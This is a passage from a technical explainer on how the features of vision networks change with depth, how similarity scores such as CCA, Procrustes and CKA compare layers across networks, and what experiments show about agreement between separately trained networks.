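Features don't change from general to specific at a fixed depth. The best layer for transfer depends on the training objective, spare depth, and the distance between tasks. The training objective has the most direct support, since Bolya and colleagues moved the best layer of an existing network by training the network further with a different objective. The evidence on spare depth also comes from controlled comparisons, but mostly in small networks, and the effect is weak or absent in networks trained on all of ImageNet. The evidence on distance between tasks is partly a correlation across datasets, supported by the experiment with increasingly damaged images. The last layer is usually a good choice for familiar kinds of photographs and a broadly trained encoder. Earlier layers are worth trying if the images are unusual or the task is unlike the training objective.

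Even when probe accuracy rises through the last layer, that layer can still be specific to the original task. A probe curve compares the layers of one network with each other, whereas Yosinski and colleagues compared features from task A with features learned for task B. Suppose the layers of a network trained on A score 40%, 50% and 60% on task B, and those of a network trained on B score 41%, 55% and 75%. The last layer of the first network is its best layer for task B, but also its most specific to A, because it falls furthest behind the matching layer of the second network, by 15 percentage points. The absence of tunnels in large ImageNet networks is therefore compatible with the late-layer losses seen in freezing experiments.

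## How the layers of two networks are compared

Researchers test whether two networks have learned similar features by showing both networks the same images and computing a similarity score from their representations. Freezing, probing and retraining instead test whether a layer's features can be reused.

Researchers cannot compare layers from two networks by subtracting one representation from the other, because the units have no shared order. A unit that detects wheels might be unit 5 in one network and unit 212 in the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that subtraction would make two layers look different even if they differed only in the order of their units. Reordering the units doesn't change what a network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Most similarity scores are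 therefore unaffected by unit order, but researchers disagree about which other differences should leave a score unchanged. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list more than thirty scores.

In the formulas below, X and Y are two representations of the same n images, with one row per image and one column per unit. Each unit's average has been subtracted from its column. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X.

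### Matching units one to one

The strictest common approach pairs each unit in one layer with a single unit in the other and averages the correlations within the pairs. The score uses the best possible pairing:

matching score = max over pairings π of (1/p) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i))

Here p is the number of units in each layer, xᵢ is column i of X, and y_π(i) is the column of Y paired with it. A score of 1 means every unit has an exact counterpart, apart from differences in scale and average.

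If the layers differ in size, their units cannot all be paired one to one. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, let units share partners. Each of the p units in X has a weight of 1/p, which can be split among several units in Y, and each of the q units in Y must receive a total of 1/q. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from unit i to unit j, the score is the largest possible value of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ).

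A wide layer would seem similar to almost every other layer under the simpler method of matching each unit to its best partner. For example, if a and b are uncorrelated units, a layer containing only a has nothing in common with a layer containing only b, yet both would match the layer [a, b] perfectly. Soft matching gives each single-unit layer a score of 0.5 with [a, b].

### Allowing rotation

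Each image can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are the activations of the layer's units. Rotating this cloud of points changes what each unit computes but leaves all distances between images the same. The Procrustes score rotates or reflects one cloud until it fits the other as well as possible:

Procrustes score = max over Q of ⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) = ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Q is a rotation or reflection, and ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of X and YQ. ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. The second form also works for layers of different sizes. Dividing by ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ makes the score independent of the overall scale of either layer.

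A comparison that ignores rotation also ignores which features individual units compute. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with the first-layer filters of an AlexNet. After a random rotation, hardly any look like edge detectors, but the two sets are still identical by the Procrustes score. They argue that the original axes matter because the nonlinear step after each layer acts on each unit separately.

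### Allowing any linear map

Linear regression predicts each unit of X from a weighted sum of the units of Y. The score is the share of the variance in X that the best prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

B can be any matrix of weights, so it can stretch, shear or mix the units of Y as well as rotate them. The score depends on which layer is used to predict the other. The layer [a, b] predicts the layer [a] perfectly, but if a and b have equal variance, [a] explains only half of the variance in [a, b].

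Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both layers alike. It finds the weighted sum of layer X's units and the weighted sum of layer Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

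The argument for ignoring linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If an invertible matrix A changes the activations from X to XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the output the same. A linear probe can compensate in the same way, so if two layers of equal width have a CCA score of 1, a probe can separate the images equally well with either.

Kornblith and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of similarity scores, object that such maps affect training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most. They also found that networks trained from different random starts have similar directions of largest variation. CCA discards this information because it counts directions of large and small variation equally.

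Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of directions with little variance. SVCCA first removes the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. PWCCA takes a weighted average of the correlations, with more weight on those whose directions account for more of one layer's activations.

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses three of these scores together to find out what two layers share. Matching compares individual units, Procrustes compares the geometry of the whole layer, and regression compares the information a linear map can extract.

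### Comparing pairs of images

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids aligning units by comparing images within each layer first. In its linear form, it takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, which gives one n×n table per layer:

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry Kᵢⱼ is large if the first network responds to images i and j in similar ways. Both tables have the same size and order, however many units the layers have, so they can be compared entry by entry:

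CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to an overall scale. The second form shows that CKA also adds up the squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, so it is 0 only if no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. Like Procrustes, CKA ignores rotation and overall scale but not the stretching of single directions.

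A nonlinear version, RBF CKA, replaces the dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two images' activations and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Another version, unbiased CKA, corrects for scores being inflated when there are few images. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an unbiased score near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance.

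Neuroscientists had already faced this problem because nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another. Their solution, representational similarity analysis (RSA), also compares tables of image pairs, but the tables usually contain distances or other measures of dissimilarity. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA and CKA are nearly the same. The squared distance between two images is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so the distances follow from the dot products. If RSA uses squared distances, centres both tables so every row and column sums to zero, and compares them with the formula above, the result equals linear CKA. Versions of RSA that compare ranks can give different results.

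Centring matters because distances are never negative. Suppose one layer places three images at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The two sets of positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances for the three pairs are 4, 1, 1 in the first layer and 0, 9, 9 in the second, so RSA without centring gives 18 / (√18 · √162) = 1/3.

### A worked example

Take four images and two units with the activations

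a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1)

In the layer [a, b], the images lie at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Tripling the second unit's activations gives the layer [a, 3b] and stretches the square into a rectangle.

For Procrustes, the dot products between the units of the two layers are a·a = 4 and b·3b = 12, and the other two are zero. The singular values are therefore 4 and 12, and the score is

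(4 + 12) / (√8 · √40) ≈ 0.89

For CKA, the dot products of the first image with all four images are 2, 0, 0, −2 in the square and 10, −8, 8, −10 in the rectangle. Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives 20 + 0 + 0 + 20 = 40. The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so the total is 160. The squared entries add up to 32 for the square and 1,312 for the rectangle, so

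CKA = 160 / (√32 · √1,312) ≈ 0.78

Rotating the original square by 45 degrees gives the new units (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. In the best pairing, each new unit has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with its partner.

A third comparison shows how much weight each score gives to large directions. Let d = (1, −1, −1, 1), which is uncorrelated with both a and b. Now compare [10a, b] with [10a, d]. These layers share one large feature and differ completely in a small one.

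| Score | [a, b] and [a, 3b] | [a, b] and its rotation | [10a, b] and [10a, d] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| CCA (average correlation) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 | 1.00 (rounded) |

In the first comparison, regression and CCA give 1 because a linear map can undo the stretching. Matching also gives 1, because correlation ignores the scale of each unit. Procrustes and CKA fall below 1 because some distances between images have grown more than others, and rescaling everything equally cannot undo that. For example, the first image is equally far from the second and third in the square, but much closer to the third in the rectangle. CKA falls further than Procrustes because it depends on the variance in each direction, which has grown ninefold along the stretched direction, while Procrustes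 depends on the spread, which has tripled.

The rotation changes which features the units compute but preserves the geometry and the information, so it lowers only the matching score. In the third comparison, CCA and matching weight the two features equally, so their scores reflect that only one of the two is shared. The other scores depend mostly on the large feature, so the difference in the small one barely lowers them. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA score even if they differ completely in features that vary little, and those features may be useful for another task.

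### More units than images

CCA has a more basic problem when a layer has at least as many units as there are images. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, in this case, a score unchanged by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish representations. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the representations have equal width and a rank equal to the number of images, meaning that no image's activations are a weighted sum of the other images' activations.

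The proof uses the fact that some invertible matrix A then turns X into Y exactly. Each unit of Y is a list of n numbers, one per image. Building it from the units of X means solving n equations with at least n unknown weights, which is always possible here, and the weights can be chosen so that A is invertible. If s is the score and Z is any third representation, then

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

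The first step holds because multiplying by A doesn't change the score, and the second because XA = Y. So a trained layer and a layer of random numbers would get the same score. Regression has the same problem with the layer used as the predictor, because 10,000 units of noise can perfectly predict any layer's activations for 10,000 images.

Convolutional layers can be this large. A layer with 16 channels of 32×32 positions has 16,384 units if every position counts separately, while the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Researchers can use more images or fewer units. Kapoor and colleagues kept only the value at the centre of each channel's map, which leaves one unit per channel. They also fitted each alignment on some of the images and calculated the score on others, so that an alignment that had overfitted the first set would score poorly.

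The theorem does not apply to matching, Procrustes or CKA, because none of them is invariant to all invertible linear maps. These measures can still give misleadingly high values when there are few images.

### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for choosing between similarity scores. If two networks differ only in their random initial weights, layer 4 of one should be more similar to layer 4 of the other than to any of the other's remaining layers. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score was highest for the corresponding layer. They also ran the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, reading the activations at four points in each of 12 sublayers.

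| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

Linear CKA almost always found the right layer in the convolutional networks, while CCA and its variants did little better than guessing, or worse. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time for these networks, which have nine layers, not counting the output layer, and about 8% for the Transformers. Normalisation was essential to CKA's accuracy, which fell to 22.2% without the division by ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, probably because layers with large activations then get high similarity scores with every layer.

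CCA did better on the Transformers, where its squared version outperformed linear CKA at three of the four points. The number of units probably explains much of the difference from the convolutional results. The convolutional layers range from 64 to 16,384 units, and a wide layer gives CCA more ways to find a good fit, whether or not it is the right layer. The Transformer sublayers all have the same width, and the test used activations for 75,804 words and word parts, far more than the number of units in a layer.

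Kornblith and colleagues did not include Procrustes or unit matching in this test. Kapoor and colleagues later used Procrustes and soft matching and found the same correspondence between layers, even when the two networks had different designs, such as a ResNet and a VGG.

The test assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) note that any test of this kind needs a clear justification for its assumption. The assumption is plausible for networks with the same design and training data, but the test covers only the ranking of layers. A score can rank the right layer first every time without showing whether a value of 0.6 means close agreement or hardly any.

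Different tests can favour different scores. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested, among other things, whether scores change when important directions are deleted from a representation. CKA and CCA often did poorly on its tests, while Procrustes did consistently well.

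## How agreement between networks changes with depth

Two networks trained on the same task from different random starts agree closely in their first layers and less in their later ones. Networks trained on different tasks show a similar decline, but most measurements are of networks trained on the same task.

### Same task, different random starts

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. The researchers paired units across networks by correlation, and also tried to predict one network's units from a few units of the other. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, while others did not. In *Individual Differences among Deep Neural Network Models*, Mehrer and colleagues (2020) compared networks using tables of how differently each network responded to pairs of images,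 instead of matching units. Changing only the starting weights led to large differences in the middle and upper layers, even though the networks were equally accurate.

In a later and much larger comparison, Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks from different random initializations, for 80 epochs on ImageNet or 100 epochs on CIFAR-100. They compared each convolutional layer with the same layer in the other network of the pair, using linear regression, Procrustes and unit matching. They fitted each alignment on four fifths of the images, scored it on the remaining fifth, and averaged the scores over the five possible splits. Each score is the correlation between one network's aligned activations and the other's actual activations, so all three methods use the same scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

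Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell gradually with depth on all three scores, in all four designs and on both datasets. Deep layers still had a good deal in common, with agreement above 0.5 according to Kapoor and colleagues. That figure must refer to the two looser scores, because the lowest unit-matching scores in the ImageNet networks were between 0.20 and 0.29. The researchers measured each channel only at the centre of its map, but using a randomly chosen position gave much the same curves. Rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values, also gave nearly identical results.

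Regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes despite its extra freedom, so to the extent that two layers agree, they mostly agree in their geometry, including which images lie close together. But even the regression scores fell with depth. Some of what a late layer computes in one network therefore cannot be recovered by a linear map from the same layer of the other, at least at the one position that Kapoor and colleagues read.

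Both networks in a pair have the same task, so this decline does not by itself indicate specific features. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks is further evidence against that interpretation. Pairs of networks with random weights agree to some extent because they have the same design and receive the same images. Training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

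These averages imply that agreement falls more steeply with depth in untrained networks than in trained ones. If the trained networks' score were 20% lower in the second half than in the first, the untrained networks' score would be about 67% lower. Networks with random weights have not learned a task that their features could be specific to, so depth alone can reduce agreement. Training makes up for much of this loss.

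Differences between the two networks may build up with depth, because each layer works on output that already differs a little and adds differences of its own. Later layers may also have more equally good options, like the wheel and headlight detectors in the car example. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar decline in human brains. They compared brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. Agreement between people fell from the first visual area of the cortex to the higher ones, even after they corrected for measurement noise.

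### Shared units

Unit matching gave the lowest scores of the three, though these were still well above chance. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether networks share individual units or only the overall geometry. They applied a random rotation to one network's activations, preserving only the geometry, and matched the units again. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the convolutional layers of the ImageNet networks.

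| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The effect varied widely between layers. In one layer of ResNet-18, the original units scored about three times as high as the rotated ones, while in one layer of ResNet-50 the difference was under 3%. The effect was generally smaller in the CIFAR-100 networks. Still, rotation lowered the score almost everywhere, so separately trained convolutional networks share some individual features.

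The nonlinear step after each convolution probably explains why. It sets negative values to zero, so activations are never negative. Rotating the activations (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), which no such layer could produce. Only rotations or reflections that reorder the units keep every possible set of non-negative activations non-negative. Real activations do not fill the whole non-negative range, so this argument explains a tendency, not an exact match.

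In vision transformers, agreement between runs also fell with depth, but rotation made no measurable difference to unit matching. Kapoor and colleagues point out that transformers use a different nonlinear function and often have none just before the output layer, which leaves more freedom to rotate. They measured only the class token, a list of activations in which the network collects information about the whole image. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that transformers can have matching units inside the attention and channel-mixing steps of each block. The running total that passes from block to block, which includes the class token, has no preferred units.

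### Unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated or noisy photographs, and objects with the texture of another class. Early layers agreed about as well on these as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but later layers agreed less. ResNet-50s trained without labels, using a method called MoCo, showed the same pattern. In late layers, agreement was lowest on the image sets where the networks were least accurate, while in early layers it was almost unrelated to accuracy.

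Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers detect universal features, such as edges and textures, while later layers encode task-specific features that are sensitive to changes in the images. The measurements fit this explanation but do not require it, because both networks again had the same task. Training pushes the two networks towards the same answers for photographs but does little to determine how they respond to a silhouette. Their late layers may therefore respond differently to silhouettes even if the features are useful for many tasks. Small differences in the early layers may also grow through the later layers.

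The link with accuracy is ambiguous too. Two networks that both classify an image correctly must have similar outputs, which tends to make their last layers similar, but two that are both wrong can be wrong in different ways. Agreement in the late layers would therefore rise and fall with accuracy whether or not the features were specific. Showing that the growing gap depends on the task would require changing the task, keeping the images and network design the same, and checking whether the gap changes.

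Kapoor and colleagues infer from the stability of the early layers that fine-tuning only the later ones might improve accuracy on unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues had found that retraining the first few layers worked best for noisy and blurred images. The two claims are compatible, because the early layers of two networks can respond to noise in the same way and still pass on signals that the later layers cannot use.

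### Different training sets and widths

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. CKA showed that networks trained on the two datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. The trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks, so the early agreement came from training and not just from the shared architecture.

This is better evidence of specificity than a comparison of two runs on one task, but one of the two networks is always compared on images from a dataset it did not train on. Kornblith and colleagues used both test sets, so their result does not depend on which network has this disadvantage. Kapoor and colleagues used altered images to show that late layers can disagree more on unfamiliar images even when the task is the same.

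For CIFAR-100 images, the baseline for the score between datasets should therefore be the agreement between two CIFAR-10 networks on those images. The correction may be small here, since the two datasets differ much less than photographs and silhouettes do.

Agreement also depends on width. When Kornblith and colleagues gave their networks more channels, separately trained networks became more similar, with CKA approaching 1. Early layers needed fewer channels than later layers to reach their maximum similarity. A narrow layer may have room for only some of the useful features, so that its random initialization determines which ones it learns, while a wide layer can learn most of them. If so, late layers diverge partly because they have too few channels. The size of this effect is uncertain, because greater width can by itself inflate similarity scores.

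### Different objectives and designs

Changing a network's training signal seems to affect mainly its last layers. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison of networks trained with and without labels. Their intermediate layers were very similar, but their final layers diverged. In the networks trained with labels, the final layers emphasised differences between classes.

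The survey also describes a comparison of convolutional networks with vision transformers in which the early layers differed and the later layers were more alike, the reverse of the usual pattern. However, a different method of comparing them showed the most agreement in early layers.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared networks by the visual concepts they respond to. Their method has four steps:

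1. Take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut them into patches, and record one layer's activations for each patch in a matrix A.
2. Find two smaller matrices whose product is close to A, so that A ≈ UW. Each of the ten rows of W is a concept, meaning a recurring pattern of activations. Each column of U gives the strength of one concept in every patch. In one network, for example, a concept responded to the tails of blue jays.
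3. Do the same for the second network, and measure the strength of both networks' concepts on a shared set of patches.
4. For each concept, find the concept in the other network whose strengths correlate with it most, and average these correlations over all concepts and classes.

In all four pairs of networks compared, agreement was highest in the early layers, fell gradually, and rose slightly again towards the last layers. The pairs were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, a small and a large vision transformer, ResNet-50 and the small transformer, and two transformers pretrained by different methods, DINO and MAE.

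The small rise at the end probably comes from shared labels, which push the last layers of two networks towards the same arrangement of classes, as in neural collapse. In all four pairs, both networks were last trained on the same labels, which came from ImageNet or, for DINO and MAE, from a collection of bird photographs. Kornblith and colleagues found a related effect in their CIFAR-10 networks. The last hidden layer has 64 units, but two runs shared only about ten directions of variation, matching the number of classes. The networks in the survey trained without labels lacked this common target, which may be why their final layers differed from those of networks trained with labels.

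Of the four pairs, only DINO and MAE learned from different objectives before fine-tuning. The first three layers of DINO agreed well with the first eight of MAE, but agreement fell considerably in DINO's later layers. Both methods are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels. The cause would therefore have to be some difference between them other than supervised versus self-supervised training, which Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

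The comparison of ResNet-50 with the small transformer may help explain the reversed pattern in the survey. The first 26 layers of the ResNet were most similar to the first four of the transformer. If researchers pair layers by relative depth, an early transformer layer may be compared with a ResNet layer that has not reached the same stage. The early layers would then seem to differ even though each has a close match at a different depth in the other network.

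Concepts also give an idea of how networks differ in the way they do the same task. The ResNet-50 and the small transformer had both learned the same 1,000 classes. One concept in the ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell, but the best prediction of it from the transformer's activations responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The transformer had a concept for mixed fruit including strawberries that the ResNet-50 could not reproduce.

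Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations underestimate agreement. If one network has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and the other has two separate ones, the correlation is low even though both networks detect the same parts. This could contribute to the decline with depth if concepts in later layers combine more parts.

### Features that many networks share

A score for a whole layer does not show which features two networks have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, divided the last hidden layers of 162 networks into parts that recur across networks and parts that do not. They used 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each network, they computed a table S of the similarity between every pair of images and approximated it as

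S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which gives every image a weight. One dimension might have high weights for animals, for example, and another for red things.

To find out how universal a dimension is, Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one and averaged over the other networks:

universality of dimension k = (1/161) Σ cos²(wₖ, w′ₖ)

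Here wₖ is the list of weights for dimension k, w′ₖ is its partner in another network, and the sum runs over the 161 other networks. The score is corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated dimensions. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same network gave a typical score of 0.84, which is a practical upper limit. Most networks had both widely shared dimensions and nearly unique ones.

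The most universal dimensions were mainly about what an object is. For each dimension, volunteers judged what the 64 images with the highest weights had in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of dimensions with low universality, compared with only 4% of those with high universality. Of the highly universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by object or meaning, sometimes along with appearance. Mahner and colleagues repeated this analysis at three earlier depths. More universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth. They had more to do with meaning in later layers, so the content that networks share changes with depth, as well as the amount.

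Removing a dimension specific to one network worsened the approximation of that network's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. A moderate score for a late layer can therefore reflect a mix of object categories that many networks represent and other structure that few do.

This is compatible with late features being specific to a task, because many of the 162 networks had learned to name objects or match images to captions, and object categories are useful for both. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours networks for tasks that people find useful. Universal dimensions are those that recur in this collection, so they may not suit every visual task.

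The collection also includes 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth and classifying objects. Because only the task differs, comparing these networks isolates its effect much better than comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional, geometric and two-dimensional tasks. The group averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection. Task type accounted for about 60% of the variation between the networks tested.

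Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor, whether design, objective or training data, explains universality. This conclusion is reasonable for the collection as a whole, but the 25 ResNets show that the task can have a large effect on the last hidden layer. Some of their other comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. For example, they used only nine networks to compare three objectives that pair images with captions or with other views of the same image.

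A low score here shows only that few other networks in the collection have the same features, which might still work on another task.

### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

There are two main explanations for why separately trained networks agree at all. One is the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed as an informal idea. It holds that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to be similar. The alternative is that networks agree because they receive similar images, have similar designs and go through similar early training, whatever solution they eventually reach.

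Yamins and Nayebi turned the contravariance principle into theorems. They start with two networks, A and B, whose layers compute

z₂ = W · φ(z₁) + b

where z₁ holds one layer's values before the nonlinear step φ, and z₂ holds the next layer's. Suppose a linear map, plus a constant, turns A's values into B's at both of these layers. Under certain conditions, the individual units that the task makes use of must then match as well, apart from their order and scale.

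The reason is clearest when φ sets negative values to zero, because its output then bends wherever a unit's value crosses zero. If A has a unit with value u and B has one with value u + v, A's output bends along the line u = 0 and B's along the line u + v = 0. A linear map can stretch or rotate the output, but it cannot remove a bend or create one for other images. The next layers can therefore correspond only if the bends in A and B match, which requires the units to match.

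Their theorem gives a lower limit on the share of A's units that have an exact match in B:

share of matched units ≥ m(ε) / d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer, and m(ε) is the fewest units a network of this design can use and still bring the loss down to ε. A task is hard in this sense if m(ε) is large. If a task needs at least 40 units in a layer of 100, at least 40% of the units must match.

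A second theorem removes the need to assume agreement at every layer. If two networks correspond linearly at the output end, and no layer has redundant units, then their units match in all the earlier layers too, except in rare special cases. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, because agreement spreads from the output towards the input. The name comes from measurements by Thobani and colleagues on AlexNet-type networks trained from different starts. Before each nonlinear step, the two networks' layers were close to linear maps of each other. After the step they differed more, and the next layer's weights reduced the difference.

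Real networks agree only approximately at the output. A version of the theorem for this case limits the share of poorly matched units in layer r to

e² · L_r² · … · L_{s−1}² / ((1 − θ)² · d_r)

where s is the layer at the output end, e is the mismatch there, θ is how closely units must match to count, and d_r is the number of units in layer r. Each L limits how much the mismatch can grow when passing back through one layer. If the L values are above 1, the guarantee becomes weaker towards the input, because more of them are multiplied together. Measured agreement is strongest near the input. The theorem does not forbid this, since it sets only a lower limit on agreement, but it also doesn't explain it. Something else must make the early layers so similar.

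The effect of width is another reason to doubt that the theory explains ordinary networks. In the example, widening the layer from 100 to 400 units lowers the guaranteed share of matches from 40% to 10%, while Kornblith and colleagues, using CKA, found that wider networks were more similar. These results do not contradict each other, because CKA does not measure matching units. But the zippering theorem applies only to networks without redundant units, and wide networks probably have many. Yamins and Nayebi say researchers still need to check whether real networks meet this condition.

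Kapoor and colleagues measured Procrustes scores between networks after each of the first ten epochs and found that most of the agreement had appeared by the end of the first, long before accuracy peaked. The scores then levelled off or, in some cases, fell slightly. Scores for the first convolutional layers hardly changed, because these layers already agreed well before training. The pattern was the same for networks trained without labels and, with one technical exception, for vision transformers.

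Two networks might agree after one epoch only because both are passing through the same temporary stage. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues also compared the partly trained networks with a fully trained one. Again, most of the agreement appeared in the first epoch, so by then the networks already resembled a fully trained network.

They conclude that image statistics, design and early training matter more than the solution the networks finally reach. This is a problem for the contravariance principle in its simple form. As the loss ε falls, m(ε) can only stay the same or rise, so the theorem's guarantee can become stronger as networks get better at the task, but the measured agreement did not keep rising with accuracy. Mahner and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation between a network's average universality and its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04 across 101 networks).

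However, the labels influence every step of the first epoch, in which a network learns from every labelled photograph in ImageNet. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure agreement within that epoch, so agreement could have grown along with the first large gains in accuracy. They also caution that their scores may miss later changes that matter for the task. The result is good evidence that the last improvements in accuracy contribute little to agreement, but weaker evidence that the task contributes little.

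Chowers and Weiss found similar first-layer energy profiles in networks trained with true and random labels, which is separate evidence that labels matter little in that layer. The results from the 25 ResNet-50s suggest that the task matters more in late layers.

To separate the two explanations, one could train networks on the same images for different tasks and compare their late layers after one epoch. If the images and network design produce most of the agreement at that point, these layers should agree almost as well across tasks as between two runs of one task. If the task already matters, they should agree clearly less across tasks.

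## Whether the measure creates the divergence

Separately trained networks are less similar in their later layers than in their earlier ones on almost every similarity score, but the scores have biases. A bias can create or hide this decline in similarity only if it changes with depth, because a bias of the same size in every layer would raise or lower all the scores equally.

### High scores for unrelated layers

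Two layers of random numbers have nothing in common, yet linear CKA can score them far above zero. Suppose X and Y each hold the activations of d units for n images, and all the numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² divided by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖, and each part is easy to estimate:

1. YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, which averages 0 but has an average square of n. The numerator is therefore about d²n.
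2. XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal. Each is a sum of n squares and so close to n, and together their squares add up to dn².
3. The remaining entries of XᵀX, nearly d² of them, have an average square of n and add about d²n. So ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn² + d²n = dn(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² is the same.

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d²n / dn(n + d) = d / (n + d)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a formula for the score of unrelated layers, which may differ in width. When both layers have d units and the score is computed on n images, the formula becomes d/(n + d + 1). With 1,000 images, unrelated layers score about 0.06 if they have 64 units each, 0.34 with 512 units and 0.67 with 2,048.

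The inflation remains when the layers do share something. If s is the score they would get with unlimited images, the same calculation gives

measured CKA ≈ (ns + d) / (n + d)

If three layers have 64, 512 and 2,048 units and true scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their measured scores with 1,000 images would be 0.81, 0.74 and 0.80. The true score halves, but the measured score stays almost flat. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that, for a fixed number of images, the measured score approaches 1 as such layers get wider, whatever the true score.

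Many convolutional networks have more channels in their later layers, so this bias hides a decline if researchers keep one number per channel. If they count every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, the bias can instead create a false decline, because early maps are large. Counted this way, layers in Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had up to 16,384 units. With 10,000 images, the formula gives 0.62 for a layer of that size and 0.01 for one with 64 units.

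Real activations inflate the score much less than independent numbers do, because units in a layer are correlated. For correlated units, the calculation gives D/(n + D), where D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary:

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

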